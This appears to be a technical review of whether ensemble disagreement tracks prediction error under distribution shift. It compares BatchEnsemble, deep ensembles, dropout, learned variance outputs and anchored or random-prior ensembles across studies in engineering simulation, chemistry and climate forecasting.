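In one regression task, Blørstad and colleagues predicted house values in California. To create a distribution shift, they chose the two most influential inputs and moved examples with extreme values of either from the training data to the test set. These examples should make up about half of the test set.

On ordinary test data, both ensembles had a spread of only 0.001. On the shifted data, it rose to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble, 0.176 for dropout and 0.386 for the deep ensemble. The larger spread doesn't by itself make the deep ensemble the best of the three, because more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs isn't always better.

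The results in Blørstad and colleagues' paper can be used to compare these variances with the size of the errors, though the paper does not make this comparison. The root-mean-square error on the shifted data was about 0.18 for both ensembles and 0.54 for dropout and the single network. The fourth column of the table gives the squares of these errors, and the last column gives the total predicted variance divided by the squared error. A well-calibrated method should have a ratio near 1.

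| | Spread | Total predicted variance | Squared error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.386 | 0.417 | 0.03 | 13 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.073 | 0.111 | 0.03 | 3.4 |
| Dropout | 0.176 | 0.226 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| Single network | 0 | 0.044 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

On average, the deep ensemble's predicted variance was about 13 times too large and BatchEnsemble's about 3.4 times too large. The two ensembles were equally accurate, but BatchEnsemble, which had less spread, estimated its average error more accurately. Dropout's average predicted variance was closest to correct, but its predictions were much worse.

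By the ambiguity identity, the average member's squared error was about 0.42 for the deep ensemble and 0.11 for BatchEnsemble. The deep ensemble's members disagreed more because they were much worse at extrapolating, and their errors largely cancelled when averaged. Sharing weights made each member better at extrapolating, which reduced the spread.

The variances behind these averages may differ greatly between inputs. Blørstad and colleagues scaled the data to lie between 0 and 1, and a quantity in that range cannot have a variance above 0.25. An average variance of 0.417 therefore suggests that on some inputs the members extrapolated far outside the possible range. The deep ensemble still had the best NLL on the shifted data, narrowly ahead of BatchEnsemble, which would be surprising if the deep ensemble's variance were 13 times too large on a typical input.

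On the other regression dataset, which records the progression of diabetes in 442 patients, BatchEnsemble matched the deep ensemble because neither had much spread. To three decimal places, the deep ensemble's spread was 0.000 on ordinary data and 0.001 on shifted data, and BatchEnsemble's was 0.001 on both. Dropout's was 0.027 and 0.029. So few patients should leave considerable doubt about the right function, and all the methods underestimated their uncertainty.

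### Testing the explanations for the conflict

Blørstad and colleagues suggest that the type of network matters. Convolutional networks apply the same filter at every position in an image, which might make it harder for the members to become different. But they acknowledge that this cannot explain the MNIST result, because those networks were fully connected, like their own.

The choice of metric explains part of the conflict. Blørstad and colleagues' main scores use the total uncertainty, which includes the members' own variance outputs or class probabilities, so a method can score well even if its members do not disagree. BatchEnsemble came third by AUROC in Paplhám and colleagues' comparison, which used the same ResNet-18 architecture as Zamyatin and colleagues. Its members may still have disagreed very little, because AUROC does not depend on the size of the disagreement. Zamyatin and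 colleagues calculated AUROC from the ensemble's confidence, so their result does not show whether the small disagreement they found was informative.

The conflict remains when we compare results for the same quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Zamyatin and colleagues measured and Blørstad and colleagues used as their epistemic estimate for classification. The table gives this divergence for ordinary test data, along with the approximate share of BatchEnsemble's parameters that belong to individual members, calculated from the reported parameter counts.

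| Dataset | Examples | Members' own parameters | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 51% | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Vowel sounds | 5,404 | 60% | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Income | 48,842 | 39% | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.4% | 0.002 | 0.037 |

BatchEnsemble's members disagreed more than the deep ensemble's on the two small datasets and much less on the two large ones. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that BatchEnsemble's diversity depends on the amount of data. It also fits a simpler explanation, that member-specific parameters make up a much larger share of small networks. The number of shared weights in an m × n layer grows with m × n, but the number specific to each member grows only with m + n. Four datasets are too few to distinguish these explanations, especially since the first three results come from one study and the last from another.

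Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of their disagreement with the 2020 results to the scale of the experiments by Wen and colleagues, who used wider and deeper networks and trained them for up to 375 epochs instead of 75. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) provide a partial test of this explanation in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*. They trained BatchEnsemble for 250 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a residual network with about 36 million parameters, and for 135 epochs on ImageNet, using a different network.

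| NLL | Single network | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Zamyatin and colleagues | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.152 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, Havasi and colleagues | 0.159 | 0.143 | 0.114 | 36% |
| CIFAR-100, Havasi and colleagues | 0.875 | 0.740 | 0.666 | 65% |
| ImageNet, Havasi and colleagues | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.877 | none |

The last column gives BatchEnsemble's improvement as a share of the deep ensemble's. A larger network and longer training seem to help on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet result shows that they do not guarantee a benefit. The larger share on CIFAR-100 again fits the explanation based on data, because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Havasi and colleagues also found that BatchEnsemble's members were more diverse than networks that share everything except the output layer, though the members'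 predictions were still significantly correlated.

Differences in data order are an unlikely cause. Zamyatin and colleagues trained every member on the same examples at the same time, whereas Wen and colleagues gave each member different ones. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) compared both methods and found only a minimal gain from giving members different examples. Gorishniy and colleagues found that sharing batches between TabM's members lowered accuracy only slightly on average.

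The initial values of the vectors also differ between the two 2026 studies, according to their appendices. Blørstad and colleagues set each entry to 1 or −1 at random, as Wen and colleagues had. Zamyatin and colleagues used the Gaussian around 1, which they describe as following the original implementation. With random signs, half of each member's weights start with the opposite sign to the shared weight, and the expected cosine similarity between two members is zero. With a Gaussian of mean 1 and standard deviation σ, only about 4% of the weights start with the opposite sign when σ = 0.5, and the expected similarity is roughly 1/(1 + σ²)². In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used σ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.1 for ImageNet, which give expected similarities of roughly 0.64 and 0.98.

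Random signs might also preserve differences better during training. For two entries with opposite signs to become equal, at least one must reach zero, where the member loses the corresponding input or output. But larger initial differences don't always help. TabM predicted more accurately when only the first layer's input vectors started at random and all the others started at 1. Blørstad and colleagues found no benefit over random signs from making the members' initial vectors orthogonal.

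An experiment to settle the matter could first retrain the MNIST networks of Zamyatin and colleagues, changing only the initial vectors from Gaussian to random signs. If the members then disagreed, initialisation would be the main cause of the conflict between the MNIST and California results. The reverse test would retrain the California networks with Gaussian initial vectors and check whether their spread on the shifted data disappears. If neither change had much effect, the next step would be to vary the number of training examples, layer width and training length separately, with both initialisations. Each run should record disagreement from the first training step, to show whether the members start out alike or become alike. It should also compare disagreement with error on each input, because the California results show that a larger spread can be a worse estimate of uncertainty.

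## Whether spread tracks error in real regression tasks

On the shifted California data, the deep ensemble's uncertainty estimate responded to the shift but was far too large on average. Users make three separate demands on an uncertainty estimate in regression:

- Size: on average, errors should be as large as the estimate predicts.
- Ranking: the estimate should be higher where errors are higher.
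- Response to shift: outside the training data, the estimate should grow at least as fast as the errors.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* has a measure for each. To check size, one divides every error by its predicted standard deviation and takes the root mean square of the results. A value of 1 is right, and a value of 3 means that errors are three times as large as predicted. For ranking, the study uses the Spearman correlation between estimate and error, which is 1 if both put the predictions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For response to shift, it uses

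growth ratio = (σ on unfamiliar inputs / σ on familiar inputs) / (error on unfamiliar inputs / error on familiar inputs)

where σ is the average predicted standard deviation. A ratio below 1 means that the errors grew faster than the estimate. The table applies these measures to three invented estimates. The errors are 1, 2 and 3 on the familiar inputs and 4, 8 and 12 on the unfamiliar ones.

| Estimate | σ, familiar | σ, unfamiliar | Errors relative to σ, familiar | Errors relative to σ, unfamiliar | Ranking, familiar | Growth ratio |
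|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.16, 2.16, 2.16 | 2.16, 2.16, 2.16 | 1 | 4 | none | 0.25 |
| Ten times too small | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| No response to shift | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

Multiplying by ten fully corrects the estimate that is ten times too small, even though it looks the worst of the three on familiar data. No constant factor can correct the other two, because one that makes σ right on familiar inputs leaves it four times too small on unfamiliar ones.

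### Car aerodynamics

The same study trained networks to predict the pressure and friction of air over a car's surface. All 3,252 training cars were fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The test cars were 100 other fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, whose rears are similar, and 100 estates, whose rears are much blunter. The study compared a deep ensemble of five networks, dropout with learned rates, and a network whose last layer is a Gaussian process with an additional variance output.

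| | 95% coverage, fastbacks | Rank correlation, fastbacks | AUROC, notchbacks | AUROC, estates | Growth ratio, estates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 68% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Dropout | 51% | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian process | 90% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

The ensemble ranked errors usefully, but its intervals were far too narrow. Noise cannot explain the narrow intervals, because the simulations always give the same result for the same car. The Gaussian process had better coverage mainly because of its variance output. Its epistemic standard deviation was only about a tenth of the total.

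The ensemble's pressure errors were only 4% larger on notchbacks than on fastbacks, so there was little for any method to detect. On estates, they were 35% larger than on fastbacks. The ensemble's spread separated most estates from the fastbacks, better than the other methods did, but it was a poor guide to how much the errors had grown, because the standard deviation of the pressure predictions rose by only 11%.

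Engineers usually want a single number, such as the drag on the whole car, and the spread at each point of the surface does not determine the spread of that number. The standard deviation of drag was 15 to 22 times as large when calculated from each ensemble member's drag as when calculated by combining the pointwise variances as if the points were independent. This can happen when a member deviates in the same direction at many points. If 400 points each deviate by 1 independently, their sum typically deviates by 20, but if they all deviate in the same direction, it deviates by 400. Even so, no method's drag uncertainty was consistently higher for the cars with larger drag errors.

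The study tested dropout and the Gaussian process, but no ensemble, on two further datasets. On one, which covers airflow around wing sections, both methods gave intervals of about the right size for familiar angles. At angles up to 2.5 degrees outside the training range, errors were 2.0 times as large as dropout predicted and 4.7 times as large as the Gaussian process predicted, even after the predicted errors were rescaled on familiar data. Gustafsson and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in image regression in 2023, where methods that were well calibrated on familiar data became overconfident on many shifted datasets.

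The other dataset contained simulated car crashes. In two of the seven test designs, the structure's rebound dominated its motion. Dropout's errors on those two were 1.77 times as large as on the other five, but its predicted uncertainty was lower, at 0.89 times the level on the other five. Both designs were within the range of the training designs, so a check for unusual inputs could have missed them too.

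### A bumper beam in a crash

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* shows opposite strengths in an ensemble and dropout. It used 90 simulations of a bumper beam hitting a barrier, varying the thickness of two steel parts, and kept five simulations for testing. The networks predicted the beam's deformation at 101 moments. The table compares the ten-member ensemble with dropout, again with learned rates. Coverage and band width are for one point on the front of the beam, and each band extends two standard deviations above and below the mean.

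| Test run | Ensemble error | Ensemble coverage | Ensemble band | Dropout error | Dropout coverage | Dropout band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.37% | 5% | 2.4 mm | 3.82% | 100% | 14.5 mm |
| 37 | 2.50% | 6% | 3.7 mm | 3.35% | 100% | 14.3 mm |
| 5 | 2.97% | 67% | 11.1 mm | 4.86% | 100% | 12.6 mm |
| 33 | 3.06% | 67% | 11.1 mm | 4.99% | 100% | 14.1 mm |
| 83 | 3.56% | 65% | 10.0 mm | 5.50% | 100% | 15.3 mm |

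Nine of the ten ensemble members each had an average error of about 2.5%. The tenth had trained badly and had an error of 6.7%. On runs 16 and 37, the nine good members gave nearly the same wrong answer. On the other three runs, the tenth member's different predictions widened the band, which accounted for most of the ensemble's coverage.

Dropout's bands always contained the true value, but they had nearly the same width on every run. The rank correlation between band width and error, calculated from the table, is 0.2 for dropout and 0.7 for the ensemble. The size of the ensemble's bands was less accurate, but their widths apparently ranked the runs by error better. Five runs are too few to establish the difference in correlation, and the ensemble's figure is probably too high because its error is averaged over members, including the one that widened the bands.

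The bumper study suggests dropout with learned rates as a possible first choice for such problems. But on the larger datasets in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, the same kind of dropout covered only 51% of the true values for cars and 49% for crashes. The two studies used related networks and the same software, but the bumper study gave ten times as much weight to the term that pushes dropout rates towards 50%, and started the rates at 10% instead of 5%. These settings may explain dropout's full coverage on the bumper as much as the method does.

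### Turbulence closures

Simulations of turbulent flow use approximate formulas, called closures, for the effects of eddies too small to compute. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* trained small networks to reproduce one closure that turns two inputs into three coefficients. Because this formula is known exactly, the study could calculate the error everywhere. It compared dropout, an ensemble of 40 networks, an exact Gaussian process, and variational inference, which here fitted one Gaussian distribution, with full correlations, over the weights of a single network.

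To create a shift, the study divided the input space into two regions, trained on one, and tested on a grid that covered both. It then swapped the regions. The miscalibration area in the table is the area between the stated and actual coverage over all interval levels, so 0 is ideal and 0.5 is the worst possible. The NLLs are in millions because they are summed over the whole grid.

| | Error, first region | Miscalibration | NLL | Error, second region | Miscalibration | NLL |
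|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.038 | 0.14 | −5.9 | 0.041 | 0.12 | −5.5 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.49 | 1,174 | 0.059 | 0.44 | 22,610 |
| Variational inference | 0.028 | 0.11 | −2.8 | 0.082 | 0.13 | −2.0 |
| Gaussian process | 0.018 | 0.36 | −3.6 | 0.028 | 0.29 | −4.4 |

The ensemble had the best NLL in both cases, although the Gaussian process made smaller errors. This is one of the better results for deep ensembles under shift. When the networks were trained on the second region, the largest errors were not at the inputs furthest from the training data. The ensemble's spread followed the errors, whereas the other methods' uncertainty increased with distance. The study shows this on maps and does not report a rank correlation.

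The ensemble's error was more than eighty times its error when trained on data from both regions, and its spread was too small just outside the training region, where a user would first need a warning. Variational inference, which samples around one solution, had about the same miscalibration as the ensemble but worse NLLs, so a single score is not enough to compare the methods.

Dropout's very poor NLL is weak evidence against the method in general, because the study's reported dropout rate is 0.1%. With 40 hidden units, about 96% of the passes would then drop no hidden units, so nearly all the members would be identical.

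### Potentials for simulating atoms

An interatomic potential gives the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the forces on the atoms follow from how that energy changes as they move. Chemists train neural networks as interatomic potentials because the quantum-mechanical calculations that supply the training data are too slow for long simulations. They often use ensemble spread to decide when to trust the networks, so this field has more evidence than most on whether spread tracks error.

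In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene. They built four ensembles of 100 members each: one from random starts (as in a deep ensemble), one from resampled data (a bootstrap ensemble), one from dropout, and one from snapshots of a single network saved every 100 epochs late in training.

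On data similar to the training data, Kurniawan and colleagues found that spread generally correlated weakly with error, except in the bootstrap ensemble. That ensemble's spread ranked errors best but often understated their size, particularly for forces. Random starts and snapshots performed very similarly, although snapshots need only one training run. If independent training made spread informative, random starts should have done better than snapshots.

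To test unfamiliar inputs, they squeezed or stretched each crystal by up to 10%, and by up to 20% for graphite and graphene. The spread rose at first, but more slowly than the error. Further from the training data, it levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four ensembles and all three materials. For stretched diamond, the predicted energy flattened when it should have risen, and the spread stayed low. Ensembles of SchNet, a graph network with a different design, were also overconfident, and their spread sometimes levelled off too.

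One possible reason is that these networks used the hyperbolic tangent as their activation function, which approaches a fixed value for large inputs. Once all the units in a layer are near their limits, each member's prediction hardly changes as the input moves further away, so the spread between members hardly grows. Kurniawan and colleagues found this saturation in strongly compressed graphene. They also found it near the normal atomic spacing, where the networks were accurate, so they do not regard it as a full explanation.

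A higher dropout rate widened the bands for diamond and reduced the overconfidence. At a rate of 80%, however, the network failed to learn the function and predicted almost the same energy at every spacing.

Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, studied large potentials meant for many kinds of material. They left each potential unchanged and used its internal representation of the atoms to train small estimators of its error. One was a shallow ensemble, whose members are separate output layers on a shared network, another was a network with a variance output, and a third measured the distance to the most similar training examples.

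The distribution-shift test used seven datasets of molecules sticking to surfaces, with no further training. The table gives the number of datasets on which estimated uncertainty was lower where errors were higher. In each column, the potential and the uncertainty estimator were trained on the same data. The smaller training set is MPTrj, and the larger one adds about seven times as many structures to it.

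| | Rank correlation, familiar data, smaller set | Reversed rankings, smaller set | Rank correlation, familiar data, larger set | Reversed rankings, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow ensemble | 0.64 | 4 of 7 | 0.41 | 1 of 7 |
| Variance output | 0.63 | 4 of 7 | 0.45 | 1 of 7 |
| Distance | 0.26 | 3 of 7 | 0.20 | 1 of 7 |

The models that ranked errors better on familiar data had more reversed rankings on unfamiliar data. Part of the difference on familiar data arises because the test structures all resembled the smaller set. Even so, a good rank correlation on familiar inputs does not show that an estimate will work elsewhere. The failures affected all three methods, so a lack of disagreement cannot be the only cause. Some combinations did rank errors well, with correlations of up to 0.76. The size of the uncertainty estimates was a problem throughout, and for some models the miscalibration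 area averaged more than 0.35 across the seven datasets.

Spread has tracked error better in other ensembles of potentials. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026) trained an ensemble on ice with up to 288 atoms and used it to make predictions for ice and liquid water with up to 1,728 atoms. The largest spread in a sample tends to rise with the number of atoms by chance alone, but here it also reflected real novelty. As the systems grew, the atoms with the largest spread had surroundings less and less like the training data, and their force errors grew too.

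The strongest correlation comes from *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025), which combined different existing potentials instead of copies of one. On test data from OMat24, a collection of materials calculations, its uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.87 with force errors and was about the right size without rescaling. Members with different designs are less likely to share an error, which may explain the result. But the confidence output of a single potential, Orb, also reached 0.87, which fits the view that a single model can rank its own errors without any ensemble disagreement. The ensemble was better at estimating the size of errors, because force errors at the same level of Orb's confidence could differ by a factor of up to a hundred.

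### El Niño forecasts under climate change

McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 networks on climate-model simulations to predict El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, and La Niña, the corresponding cooling. Each network used three months of ocean temperatures, heat content and winds to predict the state of the Pacific in each of the next 24 months. The target was a number sorted into four classes, so this is a classification task, but it can still test disagreement between networks under a realistic shift.

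One ensemble was trained on the simulated years 1850 to 1949, another on 1850 to 2024, and a third on 1850 to 2098. From about 2040, the members' NLL and disagreement both rose. They rose more in the two ensembles that had not been trained on the later climate, as expected if disagreement reflects missing knowledge.

The members' own uncertainty, which is meant to represent noise, was less reliable. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, it fell slightly in the later climate even though the forecasts became worse, which would have misled a user who relied on it. By contrast, Abe and colleagues found that disagreement between image classifiers added little to the members' own uncertainty. McAfee and Barnes did not repeat that test, because they did not compare inputs for which the members' own uncertainty was equal.

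Accuracy fell most for forecasts that started from La Niña, but disagreement rose by similar amounts for all starting conditions, so it did not show which forecasts would lose the most accuracy. McAfee and Barnes conclude that disagreement can signal a harmful shift but is not designed to predict the resulting errors.

The ensembles also misjudged their uncertainty in the familiar climate, but there they overestimated it for short-range forecasts. The members were well calibrated individually, and averaging made the predictions more accurate without making them correspondingly more certain. When the members' own uncertainty is already right, adding their disagreement can make the total estimate too large.

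### The variance output as a second source of failure

Many regression networks also output a variance, and its failures can look like failures of the ensemble. The cause lies in how the NLL changes with the two outputs. For a target y, a mean μ and a variance σ², the derivatives are

∂NLL/∂μ = −(y − μ)/σ²

∂NLL/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ⁴)

The derivative of the loss with respect to the mean contains the error divided by the variance, so an example with a large predicted variance has little influence on the mean. The derivative with respect to the variance is zero when σ² equals the squared error, so training can raise the variance to match the error instead of correcting the mean.

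Suppose a network predicts a variance equal to the squared error on each of two examples. One has an error of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, and the other has an error of 2 and a variance of 4. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the predicted mean have sizes 0.1/0.01 = 10 and 2/4 = 0.5, so the gradient is 20 times as large for the example with the smaller error. Training can therefore do little to improve the fit on the worst-fitted examples and treat their errors as noise, which *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) calls "optimization laziness".

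Seitzer and colleagues analysed the problem in 2022 and proposed a modified loss called β-NLL. As *CAAL* (2026), a study of atmospheric regression, writes it, the loss for each example is

β-NLL = (σ²)^β × NLL

where training treats the factor (σ²)^β as a constant. The derivative for the mean then becomes −(y − μ)(σ²)^(β−1). With β = 0 this is the ordinary NLL, and with β = 1 the mean learns as it would from squared error. With β = 0.5, the two examples above pull equally hard, because 0.1/√0.01 and 2/√4 are both 1.

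Later work has found that this is not always the main difficulty. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) generally did not see the slow learning of the mean that earlier papers describe. On a standard molecular dataset, ordinary NLL training gave an average error about 4% higher than constant-variance training for one energy and about 5% lower for another. *Halo* (2026) reports that learning a variance with β-NLL (β = 0.5) can even improve a forecast's accuracy.

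Jordahn and colleagues found the opposite problem, which is more serious. A large network can fit its training data almost exactly, including the noise. When the error is zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to the variance is 1/(2σ²), which is always positive, so each training step reduces the variance. The derivative grows from 50 at a variance of 0.01 to 500 at 0.001, so the decline accelerates. Without separate data to correct them, the variances shrank almost to zero and were extremely poor on new inputs.

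The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the fit isn't exact, because a model's errors are smaller on its training data than on new data. In linear regression with 100 data points, 50 weights and a noise variance of 1, the average squared error is 0.5 on the training data and 1.5 on new measurements at the same inputs. A variance learned from the training errors is therefore a third of what it should be for predicting those new measurements.

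Changing the loss does not remove this gap. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested β-NLL and a related loss on networks that infer a simulation's parameters from its output, and both remained overconfident. β-NLL achieved less than a tenth of the improvement in log-likelihood that cross-fitting did. Cross-fitting learns the variance from errors on data that was not used to train the mean. The method was also overconfident when it learned the variance from errors on the mean's training data instead.

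When an ensemble's members agree, their spread cannot make up for learned variances that are too small. In the linear example, every member would learn a variance of 0.5, and the spread would have to be 1.0 to bring the total to 1.5. But every training run reaches the same solution, so the spread is zero. On the road network described earlier, averaging five overconfident graph networks also left the NLL almost unchanged.

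Jordahn and colleagues instead train the mean first, then fit a simple variance output on separate data, using activations from several layers of the trained network. For one of the molecular energies, this lowered the NLL from −2.85 with a constant variance to −3.46, without changing the predicted means. Ordinary NLL training reached −2.93. For another property, the method did worse than ordinary training, with an NLL of −1.04 against −1.36.

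They use several layers because a network trained only to predict the mean may discard information that the variance needs. Suppose the mean depends only on x₁ and the amount of noise only on x₂. The network can then ignore x₂ without making its prediction of the mean any worse, and a variance output attached to its last layer can't recover how the noise varies with x₂.

They also explain why regression is more vulnerable than classification on unfamiliar inputs. A smooth classifier that is certain of one class at one input and of another class elsewhere must make uncertain predictions in between. But a regression network's mean can change smoothly from one value to another while its variance stays tiny. This weakens the argument that the members' own uncertainty can replace disagreement between them in regression. The results from Schmid and colleagues are consistent with this. On up to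 four of the seven shifted datasets, the variance outputs they tested tended to be higher where errors were smaller.

### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence best supports using spread to rank predictions on familiar inputs by their likely error. In the car study, spread had a rank correlation of about 0.55 with error across points on the same car, which is enough to show an engineer where a prediction is doubtful. Spread was less useful for choosing which cars to recompute. Recomputing those with the highest uncertainty reduced the remaining pressure error only modestly, according to the study.

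Using spread to choose new data to label is also reasonable, because spread only has to rank the candidates usefully, even if its size is wrong. In the study of ice and water, the atom with the largest spread was both badly predicted and unlike the training data, so a new calculation there would add useful information. That study did not measure how much adding such data improved the network, and choosing by spread will still miss errors that all members share.

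Selecting structures by a fixed uncertainty threshold needs more care than selecting them by rank. *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that studies of potentials have used force-uncertainty thresholds from 0.2 to 2 eV/Å to decide which new structures to add. It proposes basing the threshold on the distribution of the potential's training errors, so that the threshold adapts to each model's accuracy.

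The evidence does not support treating spread as a guaranteed interval. The bumper ensemble's predictions were accurate to within a few per cent, yet on one run its 95% band contained the true value only 5% of the time. Correcting the size of the spread on familiar data does not guarantee that it will be right on other data, as the wing-section results showed.

Low spread doesn't show that a prediction far from the training data is reliable. In the carbon study, spread could fall as the crystals became less like anything in the training set. Comparing the inputs directly with the training data would have given a better warning, because the arrangements in the diamond test hardly overlapped with it, even though the ensembles' spread was low. High spread is still a reason to check a prediction, and it did detect most of the estates and the changing climate.

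## Whether missing disagreement can be restored

Ordinary training does not encourage the members of an ensemble to disagree. Several methods try to change the training so that it does. Others leave training unchanged and either draw extra samples around each trained member or correct the intervals with held-out data.

### Random prior functions

Osband and colleagues give each member a second network that they never train. They build each member as follows:

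1. Give a trainable network f random initial weights.
2. Make a noisy copy of the training data, by adding random noise to the targets or by resampling the examples.
3. Draw a second network p with its own random weights, and freeze it.
4. Train f so that the sum f + βp fits the noisy data, where β sets the size of the random function.
5. Use the same sum for predictions.

At the training inputs, f learns to compensate for p, so the members nearly agree. Elsewhere, training doesn't force f to compensate for p, and each member has a different p, so the members can disagree. In the wide-network formula, p acts as an extra initial function, so a larger β increases the spread without changing the average prediction.

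If an agent has never received a reward, for example, every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. The random functions make such agreement unlikely, so some member will usually predict that an unvisited place is worth trying.

### Anchoring each member to its own random draw

Weight decay pulls the weights of every member towards zero, which is how it removed the ensemble's spread in the earlier two-weight example. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, pull each member towards a different point instead. For member j, they draw an anchor a from the prior distribution over weights and minimise

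loss = (1/N) Σₙ (yₙ − f(xₙ))² + (1/N) Σᵢ (σ²/λᵢ)(θᵢ − aᵢ)²

where σ² is the noise variance and λᵢ is the prior variance of weight i. The anchor stays fixed throughout training. They got better results when training started from weights other than the anchor.

### Why this restores a posterior in a linear model

Osband and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, a member trained with an anchor and noisy targets is an exact draw from the posterior. The two-weight example shows how this works. The model is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, all N training inputs are (1, 0), and the noise and both weights have a prior variance of 1. Let ỹₙ be a target with fresh noise of variance 1 added. The member minimises

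Σ (ỹₙ − w₁)² + (w₁ − a₁)² + (w₂ − a₂)²

which gives w₁ = (Σ ỹₙ + a₁)/(N + 1) and w₂ = a₂. The N added noises and the anchor a₁ each have variance 1, so the variance of w₁ across members is (N + 1)/(N + 1)² = 1/(N + 1). The variance of w₂ is 1. Both are the exact posterior variances. Adding a random linear function gives the same result if the penalty applies to the trainable part, because the sum of two linear functions is a linear function with the summed weights.

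Pearce and colleagues leave out the noise on the targets. The variance of w₁ is then 1/(N + 1)², which for nine training points is 0.01 instead of the correct 0.1, while the variance of w₂ is still correct. More generally, if the data reduce the variance in some direction to a fraction s of its prior value, this version reduces it to a fraction s². The result is correct where the data don't reduce the variance (s = 1), almost correct where they reduce it nearly to zero (s near 0), and too small in between.

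Pearce and colleagues argue that wide networks have many weights close to the two favourable cases. For example, if a hidden unit is inactive over the whole range of the data, its output weight affects predictions only outside that range. On Boston house-price data, they compared anchored ensembles with the exact Gaussian process for a very wide network. The difference shrank as they added hidden units and ensemble members, but some remained with 40 networks of 1,024 units each.

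The restored uncertainty depends on the prior. If the anchors had a variance of 100, the spread at the unfamiliar input (0, 1) would be 100 instead of 1, and we could not tell from the training data which is right. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs are therefore only as good as the assumption about how much functions can vary there.

### Evidence for random priors and anchoring

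Pearce and colleagues compared anchored ensembles with the published results for deep ensembles on ten regression datasets. The table gives the NLL on seven of them, ordered by estimated noise variance.

| Dataset | Noise | Deep ensemble | Anchored ensemble | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | almost none | 1.38 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Naval | almost none | −5.63 | −7.17 | −10.05 |
| Yacht | almost none | 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
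| Power | 0.05 | 2.79 | 2.83 | 2.80 |
| Concrete | 0.05 | 3.06 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| Protein | 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Song | 0.7 | 3.35 | 3.60 | 3.62 |

Anchoring helped most where the data had almost no noise, so most of the uncertainty was epistemic. But the deep ensembles predicted the noise variance, while the anchored ones assumed it was constant, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of anchoring. The test data also resembled the training data.

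In a cleaner experiment, Pearce and colleagues trained ensembles of five classifiers on pictures of clothing, changing only the weight penalty between ensembles. They then counted how often each ensemble gave a class at least 90% probability on images of pure noise. This happened for 4.5% of the images with no penalty, 14.3% with ordinary weight decay and 0.6% with anchoring. Accuracy on clothing was 89.0%, 87.8% and 88.0%, respectively.

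Osband and colleagues' evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In one task, an agent moves down a grid of N rows and must step right every time to reach a reward of 1. Each step right gives a small negative reward, so every other strategy has a total reward of zero or less. With ensembles of 20 networks, only the agent with added random functions learned to solve large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as N³. Anchoring the weights brought little or no benefit. Osband and colleagues suggest that penalizing a very large number of weights may have little effect on the predictions, whereas adding a random function changes them directly.

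These tasks reward an agent for exploring, which requires disagreement in unvisited places, but the spread doesn't have to be the right size. The results are therefore good evidence that random functions restore disagreement, but weak evidence that the resulting intervals are correct.

Neither method needs extra training runs. Anchoring requires one more stored set of weights per member during training. Random functions also require running a second network for every prediction after training, and choosing a value for β.

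### Pushing weights apart

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, let the members interact during training. Each step changes the weights of member i by a small multiple of

∇ log p(wᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)

where the gradients are with respect to wᵢ and k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = exp(−‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²/h). The first term moves the member towards weights with a higher posterior probability, as in ordinary training with weight decay. The function k is 1 for identical weights and falls towards zero as they separate, at a rate set by the bandwidth h. Its gradient points towards the other member, so subtracting it pushes the two apart.

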